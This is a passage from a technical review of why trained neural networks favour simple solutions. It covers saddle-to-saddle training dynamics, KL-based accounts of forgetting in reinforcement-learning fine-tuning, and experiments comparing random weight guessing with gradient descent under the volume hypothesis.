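Their explanation starts with the best fit that a network with one hidden unit can reach. Adding a second unit with all its weights at zero leaves the predictions unchanged and the gradient at zero, but the larger network can usually improve from there, so the point is now a saddle. Two nonzero units with identical weights also act as one, and they stay identical because they receive identical gradients. Training can therefore pass near solutions that use one unit, then two, and so on.

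These facts hold for fully connected, convolutional and attention layers, but they show only that such a path exists. For training to follow it, some part of the network must grow much faster than the rest. In linear networks, this difference comes from the data, because directions with larger singular values grow faster. In networks whose hidden units depend on the square of their weights, including a simplified form of attention, it comes from the initial weights.

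The growth equation dx/dt = x² illustrates the second mechanism. If two units start at 0.01 and 0.005, the larger reaches 1 at t = 99, when the smaller is still about 0.01. If both instead grew exponentially at the same rate, the larger would stay twice the size of the smaller. Changing the data should therefore affect the plateaus most in linear networks, while changing the spread of initial weights should affect them most in the quadratic ones. Zhang and colleagues' arguments about how training moves between saddles are partly heuristic and focus on two-layer networks.

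Results for other nonlinear networks are also partial. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* studies how a deep ReLU network with small weights leaves its first saddle, at zero. Along the best escape direction, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other. In layer 16 this guarantees only a factor of 2, so the weights may be far from rank one. The paper suggests, but does not prove, that training then visits further saddles.

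*SGD Learning on Neural Networks* measures complexity by the "leap", roughly the largest number of new inputs a network must learn at once. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1, because each term adds one input to those already learned, while x₁x₂x₃ alone has leap 3. The paper conjectures that, with d inputs, training time grows roughly as d² for a leap of 1 or 2 and as d³ for a leap of 3. It proves a version of this for two-layer networks trained with a modified form of SGD on certain functions of Gaussian inputs, and shows that these networks learn the relevant inputs in sequence.

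### Reinforcement learning and the nearest solution

Fine-tuning starts from a trained language model, so the relevant preference may be for solutions close to that model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) finds such a preference in on-policy reinforcement learning, which uses a reward to train a model on answers it has sampled itself. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to imitate answers from elsewhere.

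They measure distance by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each answer:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

Suppose the starting model π₀ gives four answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and only the second and third are correct. Of the trained models π that are always correct, the closest to π₀ gives those two answers probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, which keeps their original ratio. Its KL divergence from π₀ is 0.80. A model trained to imitate examples containing only the third answer is also always correct, but its divergence is 1.90.

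KL divergence is the Bregman distance for the potential Σ π ln π, and the main theorem resembles the one for mirror flows. Among the policies that always earn the reward, policy gradient training converges to the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. The theorem assumes a finite set of answers, a reward of 0 or 1, and a convex family of possible policies. The policies a neural network can represent may not form a convex family.

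The theorem is an idealisation of policy gradient training, because its proof treats training as a series of exact projections. Ordinary gradient flow on the model's logits, the scores that determine its probabilities, changes the ratio in the example. It raises the logit of each correct answer in proportion to that answer's probability, so the second answer becomes more likely relative to the third.

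In the main experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up an object. Reinforcement learning used a reward based only on success or failure, with no penalty for KL divergence. It improved performance on the new tasks with little loss on older ones. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but reduced performance on older ones much more.

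A smaller experiment tested why reinforcement learning forgets less. A network had to classify MNIST digits as even or odd, and could answer with any digit of the right parity. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. The researchers also constructed the training labels with the smallest possible divergence, and supervised fine-tuning on these labels forgot even less than reinforcement learning did. The advantage therefore comes from the solution that training reaches, which other methods can reach too.

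The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀‖π), which reverses the order of the two models in the theorem. It is infinite if the trained model gives zero probability to any answer the starting model might produce, so it cannot rank the perfectly correct policies in the example. The theorem's version, KL(π‖π₀), explained 93% of the variation in the digit experiment.

To find which part of reinforcement learning matters, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training objectives on the science task. The two that used the model's own answers stayed closer to the starting model than the two that used outside answers, whether or not they also trained on incorrect answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the reduced forgetting to on-policy data. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from the initial model alone was not enough, but generating new answers at every epoch greatly reduced forgetting.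 Neither the theorem nor these experiments explain why a larger KL divergence on a new task damages older abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues also did not test the largest models.

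## Does the architecture favour simple solutions without the optimiser's path?

In the explanations so far, trained models are simple because of the path that training takes. A rival explanation is that most weight settings that fit the data compute simple functions, so almost any search would find one. This is called the volume hypothesis because it concerns how much of the weight space each kind of solution occupies.

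Very different optimisers give similar results, which is one reason to take seriously the idea that the architecture itself favours simple solutions. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* trained the same image network with 11 gradient methods and two methods that use no gradients. All 13 versions predicted far better than a linear model.

### Random fits in a linear model

The volume hypothesis fails in linear regression. In the running example, exact fits satisfy 2β₁ + β₂ = 2. If we repeatedly draw both coefficients uniformly between −10 and 10 and keep only the draws with almost zero loss, the fits we keep are spread evenly along this line. Only about 4% have an ℓ2 norm within 10% of the minimum, and 3% have a coefficient smaller than 0.1 in absolute value.

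Drawing the coefficients from a standard Gaussian favours smaller values, but each accepted fit is still the minimum-norm fit (0.8, 0.4) plus a random multiple of (1, −2), a direction the data do not constrain. With 100 examples and 1,000 inputs, there are 900 such directions, which together add about 900 to the squared norm.

In linear regression, gradient flow from a random Gaussian start gives exactly the same distribution of solutions as random guessing, because it never changes the part of the starting weights that the data leave unconstrained. The advantage of gradient flow over random guessing therefore comes from starting at or near zero.

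### Why redundant weights favour simple functions

Many settings of a neural network's weights compute the same function, unlike in a linear model, where each setting of the coefficients computes a different one. A simple function tends to have more such settings than a complex one.

A network with one input x and two hidden ReLU units computes c₁σ(a₁x) + c₂σ(a₂x). If each of its four weights can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 81 settings. Of these, 29 compute the zero function, 40 compute a function that needs only one unit, and 12 compute a function that needs both. Most settings compute the simpler functions because a unit has no effect if either of its weights is zero.

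If the only training example has input 1 and target 1, fourteen settings fit it. Ten compute σ(x), which needs one unit, two compute |x|, and two compute x. A random fit therefore has a 71% chance of being the one-unit function, although nothing in the search favours it. With a third hidden unit, the chance falls to 56%, because there are more ways for an unnecessary unit to be active.

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) turn this argument into a guarantee in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*. They assume that a narrow network, the teacher, produced the labels, and they repeatedly draw random weights for a wider network, the student, until it fits the training set. Let p be the fraction of the student's weight settings that compute the teacher's function exactly. Random guessing finds one of these after about 1/p attempts on average, so it usually stops by then. A function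 with an error rate of at least ε fits n random examples with probability at most e^(−εn). The chance that guessing stops at such a function is therefore at most roughly e^(−εn)/p, which is small once n is well above ln(1/p)/ε.

The student can copy the teacher by matching the teacher's units with some of its own and setting the output weights of the rest to zero. The input weights of those remaining units can then take any value. Suppose there are 100 inputs, the teacher has 5 hidden units, the student has 1,000, and each weight has 16 possible values. Copying the teacher fixes 500 input weights and 1,000 output weights, so ln(1/p) is at most 1,500 × ln 16, or about 4,200. An error rate of 10% requires about 42,000 examples. A standard bound that counts all 101,000 student weights would give 2.8 million.

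Most of that proof needs weights that can take only a limited set of values. If weights vary continuously, the settings that copy the teacher exactly have zero volume, so *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) counts approximate copies instead. It gives the student's extra units tiny input weights and strongly negative biases, so these units output zero and their output weights can take any value. The weights that copy the teacher can vary within a narrow range, provided small changes do not alter the teacher's predictions much.

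For a teacher of width w and depth d and a student of width W and depth D, the resulting bound on the error rate is of order wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors. A prediction counts as an error if it misses the true value by more than a chosen tolerance. The bound extends to corrupted labels but becomes weak. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong and the network is suitably deep, the bound is of order Wε. With a width of 100, corrupting 1% of the labels gives a bound of order 1, which guarantees nothing.

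These theorems require the true function to be close to a small network. Madhow and Wang also acknowledge that the learning rule is unrealistic, and chose it to isolate the architecture's contribution. The results show that randomly sampled networks that fit the data can predict well, but not that gradient descent behaves like random sampling or gains nothing from the path it takes.

Experiments on random networks also support the claim that simple functions are common. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) shows that the probability of a function under random weights can fall roughly exponentially with its complexity, according to a summary by Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. The preference weakens, and predictions get worse, when the network is in a "chaotic" regime, so even deep networks do not automatically favour simple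 functions.

### Guessing until a network fits

The most direct test is to draw random weights until a network fits a small training set, then compare its test error with that of a gradient-trained network of the same architecture. Chiang, Ni and colleagues called this method guess-and-check in their 2023 paper *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. They used LeNet, a small image network with more than 10,000 parameters, and drew every weight uniformly from −1 to 1. The task was to distinguish two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10 using 2 to 32 training images. LeNet was large enough that it could fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, but the randomly drawn networks that fit the training images reached test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD.

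The training sets were tiny because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of images. Someone who labels images by flipping a coin gets 16 labels right once in 65,536 attempts and 32 labels right once in 4.3 billion. With ten classes, guessing 30 labels correctly takes about 10³⁰ attempts. A network's chances differ from a coin's, but they also fall quickly as the training set grows. For larger sets, Chiang and colleagues used searches that change weights by trial and error. These searches also gave accuracy similar to SGD's, but they note that this does not directly support the volume hypothesis, because these searches also follow a path.

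Chiang and colleagues also made their comparison with SGD conditional on loss. Because scaling up a correct classifier's weights lowers its loss, they normalised the weights and compared networks with similar normalised losses. Random fits mostly had higher losses than SGD solutions, and they say that SGD would do much better without this matching. One can defend the choice by arguing that the optimiser's role is to lower the loss, while the architecture determines how well networks with a given loss predict. But a low normalised loss means the network separates the training classes by a large margin, and a preference for large margins is one of the implicit biases in question.

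Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem with the starting weights. They trained 2,000 LeNet networks with SGD and 2,000 with guess-and-check, on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started with weights between −1 and 1, its average test accuracy was 83.6%, and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, which scales the weights to the size of each layer, SGD averaged 96.3%.

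The original weights were so large that the network's outputs were large too. As soon as SGD got the labels right, the loss and its gradient nearly vanished, and training practically stopped with small margins. Scaling the weights down cut SGD's error rate from 16.4% to 3.7%. It didn't affect guess-and-check, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of this network by a positive constant leaves every decision the same. Since the available classifiers and their volumes didn't change, SGD's improvement is strong evidence that the path matters, at least with 16 training images.

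Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but SGD still improved their test accuracy in almost every case.

### Larger training sets

In other experiments, however, typical fits predicted better than trained networks. These experiments use methods from statistical physics to measure entropy, which here means how many weight settings give a particular training loss and test accuracy. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) found that the most common kind of fit in a simple network had much higher test accuracy than a typical trained one. Pakman and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to many classification and regression models. The most common fits often predicted as well as those from carefully tuned SGD, or better, although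 in one case the advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the disagreement came from the amount of data, since the experiments favouring SGD used at most 32 images. They tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images with ten classes, in networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1. They ran a random walk that flipped a few weights at a time, rather than waiting for a lucky guess. During the walk, they kept a running estimate of how many weight settings gave each combination of training and test accuracy, and used it to steer the walk away from common combinations. Once the walk visited all combinations about equally often, the estimate was close to correct. The longest run took 645 hours.

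The table shows test accuracy for their base network, which has about 76,000 weights. The accuracy given for random fits is the most common one among networks that fit every training image. The last column is the error rate of random fits divided by that of gradient descent, calculated from these figures.

| Dataset and training images | Random fit | Gradient descent | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
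| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the dataset grows. The gap in percentage points does shrink, with exceptions in their deeper network, but part of the decline on MNIST occurs because both methods get closer to 100% accuracy. The ratio of random fits' errors to gradient descent's errors was higher at 600 images than at 30 in all three MNIST networks, and lower in all three Fashion-MNIST networks. The experiment makes the conflicting results easier to reconcile, but it does not show that the advantage disappears, because gradient descent was still ahead in every comparison.

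The networks with binary weights also differ from ordinary ones in that gradient descent cannot make small changes to a weight that must be 1 or −1. The gradient-trained networks therefore needed a special procedure, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

Typical fits can have high accuracy without being simple by every measure. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared sampled networks with networks trained by AdamW on modular arithmetic, then made both memorise new, noisy data. The sampled networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75%. Yet the sampled networks had higher effective rank both before and after memorising the new data. If they are robust because they occupy a large volume, then large volume does not favour low rank here.

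### Width and depth

Changing a network's size could show whether the benefits of overparameterisation come from the architecture or the optimiser. If widening the network improves SGD but not random fits, the benefit must come from SGD. Peleg and Hein found this pattern in three architectures, with up to 32 images from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR-10. Extra depth made random fits worse and made SGD worse or left it about the same, so they attributed the effect of depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful with more data.

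Other results disagree:

| Source | Random fits in wider networks | Random fits in deeper networks |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Better at equal normalised loss | – |
| Peleg and Hein | About the same | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | Better in five of six comparisons | Better in three of six, worse in three |
| *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* | – | Better |

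Some of the disagreement comes from how the loss is normalised. Peleg and Hein reproduced the improvement with width when they normalised the loss as Chiang and colleagues had. But when they normalised by an estimate of how fast the output can change with the input, random fits at equal loss got worse with width. They therefore based their own conclusion on average accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

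Matrix factorisation shows that width and depth can have opposite effects even in theory. Suppose three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are 1 and the fourth is missing. The matrix has rank one only if the missing entry is also 1. We can write the matrix as W₂W₁ and draw all the weights from Gaussian distributions, scaled so that each entry of the product has variance 1.

With one hidden unit, the product always has rank one, so every fit has the correct missing entry. With very many hidden units, each entry is a sum of many small random terms, and the four entries become independent Gaussian numbers. The three known entries then carry no information about the missing one, which falls within 0.1 of the correct value only 5% of the time. With gradient flow from very small weights, the missing entry approaches 1 at any width, because the first direction to grow can fit the three known entries on its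 own.

Depth helps random fits in this example. In a long product of random 2 × 2 Gaussian matrices, each extra factor typically halves the ratio of the smaller singular value to the larger one. After ten factors, the ratio is around 0.001 and the product is almost rank one. Random weights in a deep factorisation therefore already favour low rank, a preference that comes from the path of gradient flow in a shallow factorisation.

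### The volume around trained networks

Sampling is infeasible for large models, but researchers can estimate how much volume surrounds a trained network. Small differences in flatness can produce large differences in volume because they multiply across many dimensions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that a minimum twice as wide along each of N parameters has 2^N times the volume. A minimum only 1% wider along each of 10,000 parameters has more than 10⁴³ times the volume.

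*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance that random initial weights would behave almost exactly like a given trained network. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimate is about one in 10^360,000,000. This covers only networks that behave like that particular model, so the chance of drawing any equally good model could be much higher.

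They also trained an image network with 3.4 million parameters to fit its training data while doing badly on a separate "poison" set. By the end of training, this network had a smaller volume around it than a normally trained one, as the volume hypothesis predicts. However, the estimates may be far from the true volumes, and they do not measure how often training reaches each region. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* points out that many small minima can together occupy more space than a few large ones.

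Scherlis and Belrose think it likely false that training samples every low-loss network in proportion to its volume, which is the strongest version of the hypothesis, because gradient descent moves much faster along steep directions than along flat ones and so does not spread evenly even within one region. They find it more plausible that the chance of reaching a whole region is proportional to its volume.

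### One parameterisation, two effects

The diagonal linear network shows why it is hard to separate the architecture's effect from the path's. If we draw each weight in the running example uniformly between −√10 and √10, each coefficient uᵢvᵢ again lies between −10 and 10. A product is small when either factor is small, so coefficients near zero are now more common, with a density proportional to ln(10/|βᵢ|). Among random exact fits, the share with a coefficient smaller than 0.1 in absolute value rises from 3% to about 14%.

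The product structure alone therefore only weakly favours sparse fits, and it favours both (0, 2) and (1, 0). Gradient flow on the same network with α = 0.01 goes to (0.996, 0.007), because the product also sets each coefficient's learning rate.

Comparing guess-and-check with SGD in a fixed architecture measures what the path adds in that architecture, but not how much of the path's bias towards simple solutions comes from the architecture. Replacing the products with ordinary coefficients would change both the random fits and the path.
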